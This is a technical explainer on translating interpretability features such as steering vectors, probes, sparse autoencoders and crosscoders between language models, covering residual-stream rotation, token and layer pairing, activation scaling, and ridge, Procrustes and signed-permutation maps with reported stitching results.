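# Translating features between language models with crosscoders and learned linear maps

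## Why a feature found in one model cannot be used directly in another

Feature transfer between language models is a group of techniques from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers find a feature in one model, such as an internal pattern that accompanies true statements, and then try to use it in a second model without repeating the search. The feature is usually a direction, a fixed pattern across the hundreds or thousands of numbers a model uses to represent each word in its context. Adding more of the pattern can change the model's output, and measuring how much of it is present indicates what information about the text the model represents.

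A direction that works in one model does nothing useful when copied number for number into a separately trained model, even if that model handles the same property just as well.

Researchers want to get around this partly to save work. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual routine, in which researchers train a tool for each new model and each layer that breaks the model's internal states into interpretable parts, write or generate a description of every part, and check the descriptions. This typically means processing billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it must all be repeated for the next model. There is also a scientific reason. If a direction from one model works in another, that looks like evidence that the two have learned something in common, though saying what they share takes some care.

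### Features, and three ways to use them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as a learned list of numbers for the token itself. Each layer takes its input from the vector through a linear projection and adds its output back. This running sum is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Its width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. If the input to that model is a restaurant review, the 4,096 numbers at the last token halfway up the stack depend on the whole review, because the attention parts of the layers have moved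 information there from the earlier tokens.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and the working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. For example, to study sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative. Subtracting the average stream vector of some negative reviews from the average of some positive ones gives a vector that points from "negative" to "positive". The assumption probably doesn't hold for everything a model represents. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, think this unlikely too, but see plenty of evidence for a weaker version, which is enough for most of what follows.

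A steering vector is a direction added to the residual stream while the model runs, to change its behaviour in a chosen way. For example, Chen and colleagues took sentences from European Parliament proceedings in English and a second language, and subtracted the average English activation from the average activation in the second language. Adding this difference to the residual stream makes the model answer an English prompt in the second language.

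A probe, by contrast, measures a property without changing the model's behaviour. It multiplies each number in the stream by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Sadeghi and Becker built probes for truthfulness from a set of questions with answers labelled true or false, and a good probe gives the true answers higher scores. In their three models, the direction that detected truthfulness best was usually not the one that changed it best, so even within a single model, it is a simplification to speak of one truthfulness direction.

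Unlike steering vectors and probes, sparse autoencoders don't need someone to name the property first. The superposition hypothesis motivates their design. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies this hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap instead of keeping them all perpendicular. This can work if only a few features are active at a time. If so, no single coordinate of the residual stream stands for one feature, and any activation is a mixture of features.

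A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate the features mixed together in a model's activations. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, has an encoder that determines when it fires and a decoder vector that it adds to the sum when it does. Puri and colleagues use a published dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model whose residual stream is only 2,304 numbers wide. One latent has the automatically generated label "Chess-related terminology and figures."

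### Why the coordinates do not match

All of these objects are lists of numbers that make sense only in the coordinates of the model that produced them. Even the length of the lists can differ. GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 numbers and GPT-2 medium has one of 1,024, so a vector from one cannot be added to an activation of the other. Activations can also differ in scale. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much activations vary, per dimension, among texts of the same class, and found a variance of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. The typical spread therefore differs by a factor of several hundred, and a steering vector of a sensible length for Llama would be negligible next to Gemma's activations.

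Neither of these is the deepest problem, because copying would fail between models of identical width and scale too. Take a trained model and pick any rotation of its residual stream. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can build the rotation into the weights without changing what the model computes. The construction goes through the model in order:

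- Rotate the token embeddings, so that the stream starts out rotated.
- In every block of every layer, put the reverse rotation into the weights that take input from the stream. The block then works on exactly the numbers it had before.
- Rotate the weights through which the block adds its output, so that the new contribution matches the rotated stream.
- Put the reverse rotation into the final step that turns the stream into word predictions.

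The new model gives the same output as the old one for every input, and every feature in it points somewhere else.

A two-dimensional example shows how rotating the space affects a probe. Suppose the stream holds (3, 1), so the probe (1, 0) gives a score of 3. Rotating the whole space by 90 degrees changes the stream to (−1, 3). The old probe now gives −1, which has the wrong sign, even though the property and how the model uses it have not changed. The right probe for the rotated model is (0, 1), which gives 3 again.

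In high dimensions, a feature direction copied from one model to another is usually irrelevant there because it is almost perpendicular to the feature's direction in the second model. After a random rotation of a space with *d* dimensions, the cosine between a feature's old and new directions is typically around 1/√*d*, or about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated the residual stream of a real model with 200 million parameters by multiplying every matrix that touches the stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, was about 3.02 before the rotation and changed only slightly, by much less than it does when the model is retrained from a different random starting point. Even models of different widths can compute the same function. *Generalized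 Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends the method to rectangular matrices, which produce a wider model equivalent to the original.

One caveat is normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block uses it. RMSNorm, the common variant in recent open models, divides the vector by a measure of its length, which rotation does not affect. But it then usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and that ties the model to particular axes. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of all the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal.

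Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, works out which coordinate changes preserve a model's function when its normalisation layers are left unchanged. In an RMSNorm model, one can generally reorder the coordinates and flip the sign of any of them, while in a LayerNorm model one can reorder them but only flip all the signs together. Even these changes can make a copied vector wrong, because coordinate 17 in one model may be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes the same function. When Sweeney applied permitted changes to seven models, their output scores moved by about 0.0001 at most. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved its scores by more than 100.

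Ashkboos and colleagues show how to move the gains and LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices without changing the model's output. After this change, the full set of rotations works again. The gains and mean subtraction therefore limit which rotations work on a model as stored, but they do not give two models a shared set of axes.

Training does not treat all directions in a model's activation space alike. Elhage and colleagues found that in a typical layer of their model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extremely large values, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause and, less conclusively, rounding error. They still suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately. But Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate, so which axis ends up with which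 content presumably depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data. There is therefore no reason to expect the same axis to hold the same content in two separately trained models.

Models with a common ancestor are the exception, because fine-tuning, which continues a model's training for some purpose, mostly preserves its coordinates. Sweeney found that 96 to 100 percent of coordinates kept their places across several descendants of Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba, so copying a feature directly is a reasonable first attempt between such models. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, which come from separate training runs, no reordering of the coordinates, with sign flips allowed, predicted held-out activations as well as a constant guess. In the pairs tested, only 0.5 to 3.1 percent of coordinates matched stably.

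Whether two representations count as the same depends on which transformations between them are allowed. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the options, which range from reordering coordinates, through rotation, to arbitrary invertible linear maps and constant shifts. Some researchers accept any invertible linear map, because the next layer could always undo it. Others argue that stretching and skewing the space affects training, and that allowing only rotations captures the practical differences better. Anyone building a translation between two models faces the same choice.

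### A fitted map or a joint dictionary

One remedy is to learn the translation from examples. Researchers run the same text through both models, record the activations in each, and fit a linear or affine map (a matrix multiplication, with or without a constant offset) that predicts the target model's activations from the source model's. They then apply the map to the feature's direction. The text does not have to relate to the feature. Sadeghi and Becker fit their maps on neutral sentences without concept labels, so the maps were not trained specifically to translate truthfulness or sentiment. The method requires a direction already found in the source model, and it produces an output for every direction, whether or not the target model has a corresponding feature.

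The alternative to translating features is to train a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models from the start. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a variant of the sparse autoencoder. Each latent has a single activation for a given input but a separate decoder vector in each model. It counts as the same feature in both models because it fires on the same data, and its two vectors can point anywhere in their respective spaces. A latent can also have a sizeable vector in one model and almost none in the other, so a crosscoder can represent features that only one model has. Training a crosscoder takes far more compute than fitting a map.

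### From image networks to language models

Both remedies grew out of an older debate about whether networks trained separately on similar tasks learn the same things. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of one image classifier from different random starting weights. The copies reached almost identical accuracy, between 58.65 and 58.84 percent. The researchers matched units across the copies by correlation and found near-perfect counterparts for some units but no close match for others. Groups of units often covered the same small subspace in different networks, even though the individual units did not correspond. The paper gives the hypothetical example of one network using six units to represent human faces and another using five.

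In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another, a technique that became known as stitching. With no map between them, the combined network was wrong more than 99 percent of the time. When the networks were joined after the fifth convolutional layer, adding a learned linear layer between them reduced the error to 50 percent, compared with 43 percent for the intact network. The error was 65 percent if the early layers came from a network trained to recognise places.

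In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) revived model stitching to test whether every network has its own incompatible internals (the "snowflakes" view) or all successful networks are alike (the "Anna Karenina" view). Their results favoured the "Anna Karenina" view. Stitching together image networks that differed only in their random starting weights raised error by at most 3 percentage points, and stitching networks trained with labels to networks trained without them raised it by at most 5.

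Work on language models came later. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was trained from. In 2025, Chen and colleagues fitted affine maps between smaller and larger models of the same family and used them to transfer probes, steering vectors and whole SAEs. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used small models' steering vectors to steer large ones. *VERS* (2026) transferred a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to related models with up to 235 billion, where it shortened the models' reasoning and reduced their expressions of doubt.

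Transfer now also works between different kinds of model. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fitted a rotation between the text-only Llama-3.1-8B and a Qwen model that takes images, using 1,446 words that did not include "dog" or "elephant". They then took the difference between Llama's directions for those two words, rotated it, and added it to the Qwen model's internal representation of a photograph of a dog. When they asked what was in the picture, the model's output was "elephant".

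### What a successful transfer would tell us

Even when a carried direction for elephants works, the two models may process the concept differently, since different computations could still produce directions that a simple map lines up. Nor is a failed copy evidence of a difference, because in the rotated-model construction every direction differs although the computation is identical. Sadeghi and Becker fit their maps without the concept texts, so a carried direction can work only as far as both models encode the concept along directions that the map puts into correspondence. They take this as a test of what the direction does in the target model, not of whether the two representations are identical. A flexible enough map may also produce part of the effect itself, so it is unclear what a working direction shows about the two models beyond the fact that it works.

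## Pairing activations when tokenizers, layers and scales differ

Fitting a linear map and training a crosscoder both require pairs of activations, one from each model, for the same text. Pairing is easy within a model family because its members usually share a tokenizer and so split text into the same tokens. Models from different developers usually split text differently. Any two models may also differ in their number of layers and in the scale of their activations. Poor pairing can make two models look less alike than they are.

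### Matching tokens

Jiralerspong and Bricken needed 100 million pairs to train crosscoders on models from different developers, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The algorithm they describe in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the text that the tokens stand for. Their example is "1989", which is one token in model A and two tokens, "198" and "9", in model B:

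1. The algorithm compares the next token of each model. "1989" and "198" differ, so there is no one-to-one match.
2. It adds a token to the window with the shorter text. This is model B's window, which now holds "198" and "9".
3. It compares the text again. Both windows now read "1989".
4. It keeps the activation at the last token of each window ("1989" in A, "9" in B) and continues with the text that follows.

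Before each comparison, the algorithm skips whitespace and special tokens. If two windows never match, it stops and keeps the pairs it has found so far, so a failure loses only the pairs from the rest of that text.

On a sample of 1,000 web pages and chats, the algorithm aligned 992 texts for Llama and Qwen, and 991 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. In each pairing, seven of the failures were chats. Most failures involved unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks, emoji made of several codes, and the box-drawing characters in program output, so the tiny share of data that is lost isn't random. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this loss doesn't prevent them from finding features, because the same features also occur in text that does align.

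Keeping only the last token makes sense because tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones. Model B's activation at "9" can therefore include information from "198", but not the reverse. The two activations also sit at the same point in the text, where both models must predict what follows "1989". But the paper describes it only as a hope that the last activation captures the whole window. This is probably least likely in early layers, where attention has had few chances to bring information forward. The activation at "198" goes unused, so a feature that is active only there never enters the training data. The remaining pair can also differ for reasons unrelated to concepts, since one activation started as the token "1989" and the other as "9".

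*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extends the algorithm to any number of models so that four small models can share one dictionary. The algorithm repeatedly extends whichever window has the shortest text until all the windows contain the same text, ignoring differences in capitalisation, spacing and Unicode form. If any window grows beyond 16 tokens, the algorithm drops the rest of that chunk of text and moves on to the next chunk.

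In a run on English educational web pages, 11,495 of 11,504 chunks aligned to the end, and 93 percent of the windows were a single token in all four models. Judging by the run's figures, the last-token rule discards between 4 and 7 percent of each model's tokens. The loss is small for English prose but larger for numbers, because the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 tokenizers split them into single digits. "1989" takes four tokens in those models, and the rule discards three of the four activations.

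Long strings of digits caused two of the nine failures, because a 17-digit document identifier exceeds the 16-token limit. The other seven came from Khmer, Hebrew and Lao. Some tokenizers split a single character of these scripts into several tokens, and an incomplete character decodes to a placeholder that matches nothing in the other models. A high success rate on English is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on other scripts.

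Ognev and colleagues also store where each window ends in the original text. They can then add a fifth model by fitting its tokens to the existing windows, without changing the data for the first four.

Using only the last token of each text avoids this problem, because by then every model has read the same text. But this gives only one pair per text, compared with about 350 per chunk in the four-model run.

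### Matching layers

The simplest rule pairs layers at the same relative depth. If the source model has *L*ₛ layers and the target model has *L*ₜ, target layer *ℓ* goes with source layer *ℓ* × *L*ₛ/*L*ₜ, rounded down. For example, layer 8 of a 16-layer target goes with layer 18 of a 36-layer source.

The main evidence for this rule comes from Wolfram and Schein (2025), *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the activation at the last token of each text. For every layer, they listed each text's ten nearest neighbours, the texts with the most similar activations. For every pair of models, they measured how much these lists overlapped between each layer of one model and each layer of the other. Neighbour lists don't depend on either model's coordinates, so this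 comparison requires no map between the models.

In every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths agreed more than other layers. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of ten neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. The depths in the matching pair are not strictly proportional, since layer 10 is 31 percent of the way through Llama's 32 layers and layer 20 is 48 percent of the way through Gemma's 42.

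The rule does worse when the models differ greatly in depth. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Mistral-7B has 32, so the rule would pair Llama's layer 15 with Mistral's layer 6. Wolfram and Schein found that the first 15 to 20 layers of such models correspond almost one to one, and that the smaller model has a compressed version of the larger one's middle layers. They suggest that models of any size need the early layers to parse their input, while the middle layers do more abstract work that a small model can do in fewer layers.

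The correspondence between the models' layers also depends on the text. It was much weaker when one model read English books and the other read German translations of them. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B matched at all depths on web text, but their late layers diverged on prompts that contained instructions. It therefore seems safer to choose layers using the same kind of text that the features will be used on.

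Another way to pair layers is to measure their similarity. Chen and colleagues fix a layer in the smaller model and choose the layer in the larger one that scores highest on singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). Let *X* be one layer's activations, with one row per token and the mean subtracted, and let *Y* be the other layer's activations for the same tokens. SVCCA first reduces each set to the directions along which it varies most, which removes noise. It then finds a direction *a* in the first space and a direction *b* in the second that maximize the correlation between the scores *Xa* and *Yb* across tokens. It finds further pairs in the same way, with scores uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations.

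A high score means that a linear map could predict much of one layer from the other, so the score is useful to check before fitting a map. However, the score weights every retained direction equally, while the squared error of a fitted map depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. The layer with the highest score may therefore not have the smallest error.

Here is how these choices compare with relative depth:

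| Layer in the smaller model | Larger model | Highest SVCCA | Same relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, 3 of 6 | Pythia-160m, 12 layers | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-2 small, 6 of 12 | GPT-2 medium, 24 layers | 10 | 12 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 20 of 26 | Gemma 2 9B, 42 layers | 33 | 32 |

In the first two pairs, SVCCA picks an earlier layer than the proportional rule does. This fits the finding that early layers correspond almost one to one.

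Both approaches assume that each layer has a single counterpart. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, drop this assumption. Their method, MATCHA, predicts each target layer from a weighted mix of all source layers. Each target layer *ℓ* has a learned query vector *q*, and each source layer *j* has a key vector *k* computed from its activation. The weight of source layer *j* in target layer *ℓ* is

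*α*(*ℓ*, *j*) = softmax over *j* of (*q*(*ℓ*) · *k*(*j*) / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax makes the weights positive and gives them a sum of 1. The keys depend on the prompt, so the weights do too. A linear projection and a small neural network, both shared by all layers, then turn each mix into a target activation.

The researchers trained MATCHA on about 1,000 prompts, using only the final token of each, for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models. They compared it with versions that kept the rest of the method but fixed the choice of layers in advance. The table gives the share of held-out prompts for which the predicted activation was closer to the right prompt's true activation than to any other prompt's:

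| Choice of layers | Equal depth | Deeper to shallower | Shallower to deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned many-to-many | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |
| Same relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Counting back from the last layer | 0.716 | 0.759 | not applicable |
| Weights from CKA | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 |

CKA (centred kernel alignment) scores how closely the similarities among texts in one layer match those in another. Here it was a worse way to pair layers than counting them.

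The learned weights mostly lie in a band around the same relative depth, with a bulge in the middle layers when the models differ in depth. When Sudakov and colleagues kept only the strongest source layer for each target layer, performance fell substantially. That test is somewhat unfair to one-to-one pairing because MATCHA had been trained to use a mix of layers. The version trained with relative depth from the start is a fairer comparison, and it still performs clearly worse than the learned mix.

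The practical gain may be smaller than the table suggests. On a measure based on next-token predictions, the learned map's lead over the best fixed rule was only about 0.01. It's also unclear how much the weights need to change from prompt to prompt. When the researchers replaced the weights with their average over a validation set, the resulting fixed map had the lowest squared error of all methods on 21 of the 42 pairs, against 15 for MATCHA. But it did much worse than MATCHA on some pairs, with about three times the error from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemma-2-2B, for example.

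A many-to-many map needs activations from the whole source model, while a steering vector or a dictionary usually belongs to one layer. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore use one layer near the middle of each model, layer 12 of 24 in GPT-OSS-20B and layer 16 of 36 in the DeepSeek model. Ognev and colleagues mostly work at about 85 percent depth, but in their own comparison, one model's latents recovered more of the variance in another model's activations at the middle layers (65 percent on average) than at the later ones (60 percent).

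### Matching scales

Suppose a typical activation has length 10 in model A and length 1,000 in model B. If a crosscoder's reconstruction error is a tenth of each length, the squared errors are 1 and 10,000. Training minimises their sum, so the crosscoder can reach a low loss while barely reconstructing A's activations. A linear map fitted in one direction is less affected by the difference in scale, because its loss contains only the target's errors and its matrix can rescale the source activations. The problem returns when one loss sums errors from both directions or from many layers.

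Jiralerspong and Bricken multiply each model's activations by a constant so that their median length is √((*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the widths of the two residual streams. This length is 64 for Llama and Qwen3-8B, both 4,096 wide, and about 59 for GPT-OSS-20B (2,880) and the DeepSeek model (4,096). Using a single constant per model keeps the activations' directions unchanged and is easy to undo when a vector is put back into the model.

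Sudakov and colleagues standardise each layer separately, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that layers with large activations don't dominate. They undo this before reporting errors, so the errors depend on the scale of the target model's activations and can't be compared across target models. MATCHA's mean squared error was 0.071 when mapping from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B and 7.8 when mapping to Gemma-2-2B, although it still picked out the right prompt about 80 percent of the time in Gemma.

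Differences in scale can affect which latents fire as well as the loss. In SharedSAE, the activations of four models jointly determine which latents fire, and their typical lengths differ by a factor of about a thousand. With unscaled activations, Gemma had 93 percent of the influence on that selection, even though the loss already measured each model's error relative to the length of its activations. Scaling the inputs to a common size still left the models' shares of the influence between 7 and 40 percent, so Ognev and colleagues normalised the selection scores themselves.

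Multiplying a model's activations by a constant doesn't fix outliers within that model. In Qwen3-8B, some activations have up to ten times the median norm, especially at the first token. At the same relative error, an activation with ten times the median norm adds as much to the loss as 100 median ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore exclude from the loss any activation with more than twice the median norm of its batch. The crosscoder then learns nothing from those positions. This probably matters little at the first token, which has no earlier text as context, but more if a feature of interest tends to occur with high-norm activations.

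Some models don't need this treatment. Ognev and colleagues looked for tokens with activations more than eight times the typical size and found none at the layers they used, even in a smaller Qwen3 model.

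## Fitting a linear map between two residual streams

Fitting a linear map between paired activations is a regression problem. Let *X* and *Y* contain the source and target models' activations for the same tokens, with one row per token and the mean subtracted. The goal is a matrix *M* that makes *Mx* close to *y* for each pair of activations *x* and *y*. Adding the means back gives a constant offset, so the complete map is affine.

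### Ridge regression

Ridge regression chooses the *M* that minimises

‖*Y* − *XM*ᵀ‖² + *λ*‖*M*‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term is the total prediction error. The second is a penalty on large entries in the map, with a strength *λ* that the researcher chooses. Setting the derivative with respect to *M* to zero gives *M*(*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*) = *Y*ᵀ*X*, and therefore

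*M* = *Y*ᵀ*X*(*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹.

The matrix *Y*ᵀ*X* measures how each target coordinate varies with each source coordinate. But source coordinates also vary with each other, so one can look predictive only because it is correlated with another that is. Multiplying by the inverse corrects for this.

The text used for fitting determines the map only along directions in which the source activations vary. If they don't vary along a direction *v*, so that *Xv* = 0, then *Mv* doesn't affect the prediction error, and the penalty sets *Mv* to zero. For a principal direction of the source activations with total squared variation *e*, ridge regression multiplies the unpenalized result by *e*/(*e* + *λ*). If *λ* is 10, a direction with *e* = 1,000 keeps 99 percent of its mapped length, and a direction with *e* = 1 keeps 9 percent. A feature that rarely occurs in the text can therefore be much too short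 after mapping, and it can point the wrong way because its components shrink by different amounts.

This problem arises with the amounts of data that researchers use. Sadeghi and Becker fitted each map on 12,800 texts, made from 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut in half. They took one activation per text, which gave them only about three activations for each of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, and chose *λ* on another 3,200 texts. The maps explained 48 to 70 percent of the variance on held-out text of the same kind, but only 13 to 47 percent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker therefore warn that when a steering vector carried between models works badly, part of the loss may come from the map and not from any difference between the models. Fitting on text closer to the concept would probably help, but it would also make the test easier to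 pass, since the map could then learn the concept's direction from the data.

Mapping in the other direction takes a second regression, which does not give the inverse of the first map, even when the models have the same width. Suppose each model has a single coordinate, *x* in the source and *y* in the target, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.7. The best prediction of *y* is 0.7*x* and the best prediction of *x* is 0.7*y*, so mapping *x* to the target model and back gives 0.49*x*.

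### The orthogonal Procrustes map

The Procrustes fit allows only matrices *Q* that rotate or reflect the space. If the models have the same width, *Q* doesn't change the length of any activation, so the only part of the squared error that depends on *Q* is −2 tr(*Q*ᵀ*Y*ᵀ*X*), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The singular value decomposition

*Y*ᵀ*X* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ

pairs directions in the source (the columns of *V*) with directions in the target (the columns of *U*), and the diagonal of Σ says how strongly each pair varies together. The error is smallest when *Q* sends every source direction exactly to its partner, which gives

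*Q* = *UV*ᵀ.

The same formula works for models of different widths, but it pairs only as many directions as the narrower model has dimensions. Mapping from the wider model discards whatever lies outside the paired directions. The map in the opposite direction is the transpose, *Q*ᵀ.

A rotation can't correct for differences in scale such as the one between Llama and Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker therefore rescale each direction to length 1 after rotating it and use the rotated directions only for probing and measuring angles, where length doesn't matter.

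Murphy and Brostow point out that as *λ* grows, the ridge regression map approaches *Y*ᵀ*X*/*λ*. This limit has the same paired directions as the Procrustes map, but it stretches each pair according to how strongly the two directions vary together, whereas Procrustes stretches all pairs equally. The two methods should therefore give fairly similar results when data are scarce or noisy and the best *λ* is large.

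### Training two maps to invert each other

Chen and colleagues train a map in each direction at the same time. Let *a* and *b* be the activations of the smaller and larger model for the same token, *F* the affine map from small to large, and *G* the affine map from large to small. The loss for that token is

‖*F*(*a*) − *b*‖² + ‖*G*(*b*) − *a*‖² + *α*‖*G*(*F*(*a*)) − *a*‖² + *α*‖*F*(*G*(*b*)) − *b*‖²,

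where each term is an average over coordinates. The first two terms are ordinary prediction errors. The other two penalise a round trip that doesn't return to where it started, which addresses the shrinkage in the example above. The researchers tried several values of *α* and settled on 1. The round-trip terms matter most for moving an autoencoder, because activations then go down to the small model's space and back up again.

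This loss has no simple closed-form solution, so Chen and colleagues use gradient descent. Their data are the first 180,000 documents of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, cut to 512 tokens each (128 for the Gemma models, to save compute). They go through the data twice but think once would probably be enough. Training the maps directly on next-token prediction instead would have required computing gradients through the later layers of both models. They estimate that, once the activations are stored, fitting a pair of maps for the two small Pythia models takes about 1 percent of the compute needed to train one sparse autoencoder on the larger of the two.

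### What stitched models can do

Chen and colleagues tested the maps by using them to stitch the early layers of each model to the later layers of the other. The table gives the average next-token loss. Lower is better, and an increase of 0.1 means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 10 percent.

| | Pythia 70m and 160m | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
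| Small model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Large model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Small early layers, large later layers | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Large early layers, small later layers | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Small, mapped to large and back | 3.62 | 3.07 | 2.53 |
| Large, mapped to small and back | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |

These results are far better than joining unrelated activation spaces without a map would give, but they vary a lot between model pairs. GPT-2 small feeding into GPT-2 medium performs almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small alone. Gemma 2 2B feeding into the 9B model has a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the intact 9B model, so the typical probability of the correct token is about 2.5 times lower.

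In all six combinations, the stitched model did worse than the smaller model on its own, and there are good reasons to expect something like this. When the small model comes first, the large model's later layers receive only what the small model's early layers computed. A linear map can rearrange that information, but it can't do the computation that the large model's own early layers would have done. When the small model comes last, the large model's richer activations have to fit into fewer dimensions, and the small model's later layers make the prediction. The small model's loss is therefore a fairer standard for judging the map than the intact large model's loss, though it isn't a strict bound, since strong later layers could in principle make up for weak early ones. For the Gemma pair, the 2B model's loss is 2.52, and the stitched model's loss is still 0.76 higher when the small model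 comes first.

It isn't clear why that combination does so badly. Chen and colleagues joined the Gemma models about three quarters of the way up, not near the middle, which left fewer layers to correct errors, and they fitted these maps on shorter contexts. But both conditions also apply in the opposite direction, where the stitched model's loss of 2.73 is only 8 percent above the 2B model's.

In a round trip, an activation goes through both maps and then continues through the model it came from, so the other model's layers never process it. A low loss therefore shows only that the two maps nearly undo each other, which the training rewarded, and not that the two models process the activation in similar ways.

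### The rank limit

The outputs of a linear map can't vary in more dimensions than its inputs. For example, a map from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium takes in 768 numbers and puts out 1,024, but its outputs vary only within a 768-dimensional subspace. In the remaining 256 dimensions, every output has the same value. If a feature of GPT-2 medium lies mostly in those dimensions, no vector mapped from GPT-2 small can point along it. With a map from GPT-2 medium to GPT-2 small, the input can change in at least 256 dimensions without changing the output.

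Chen and colleagues say this partly explains why a carried autoencoder reconstructs the larger model's activations poorly. Their round trips give a rough estimate of the limit's effect. Mapping GPT-2 medium's activations into 768 dimensions and back raises its loss by only 0.04, while the same procedure raises Gemma 2 9B's loss by 0.30. Some of the increase will be due to an imperfect fit, so the limit on dimensions may account for less. However, a feature that is active on one token in 100,000 could vanish completely without visibly changing the average loss.

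### How much freedom the map needs

A map fitted with ridge regression can rotate, stretch and skew the space, while one fitted with Procrustes can only rotate or reflect it. Stricter options include only reordering the coordinates or leaving them unchanged. A more flexible map can fit more kinds of difference between models, but it needs more data. For two 4,096-dimensional streams, a general linear map has almost 17 million free parameters and a rotation has about half as many. The right amount of flexibility depends mainly on how the models are related and what the map has to translate.

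For models descended from the same base model, the natural candidate is a signed permutation, which reorders coordinates and flips some of their signs. Sweeney fits one by computing the correlation between every coordinate of one model and every coordinate of the other, then choosing the one-to-one matching with the highest total absolute correlation. Coordinates whose correlation with their match is negative are flipped. Using absolute values is essential because a flipped coordinate has a strongly negative correlation with its true partner. When Sweeney scrambled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters in a known way, this method recovered every position and sign, while matching on signed correlations recovered only about half the positions.

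Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't scramble a model's coordinates. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and a version with further training on mathematics, fitting on one set of prompts suggested 29 sign flips, but none were consistent across four sets. Fitting a map could even increase reconstruction error. When Sweeney moved a sparse autoencoder from the base model to the mathematics model, the normalised error was 0.67 with the coordinates unchanged, 0.94 with a fitted signed permutation and 1.12 with a fitted rotation. Results for a sentiment steering vector were mixed. The rotation gave the strongest effect from the base model to the mathematics model (1.34, against 1.18 for a plain copy) but the weakest in the opposite direction (0.79 against 0.94). For closely related models, a fitted map is therefore worth using only if it outperforms a plain copy.

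Sweeney fitted each type of map between the separately trained Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 70,000 activations, then measured how well it predicted new ones. An *R*² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the map does no better than always guessing the average.

| Map from Qwen2-1.5B to Qwen2.5-1.5B | Held-out *R*² |
|---|---|
| Coordinates left alone | −0.971 |
| Coordinates reordered | −0.742 |
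| Coordinates reordered, with sign flips | −0.722 |
| Rotation | 0.146 |
| Ridge regression | 0.467 |

Mixing the coordinates is clearly necessary here, and a rotation gets less than a third of the way to ridge regression's performance. Differences in scale, which a rotation can't correct, may explain some of that shortfall.

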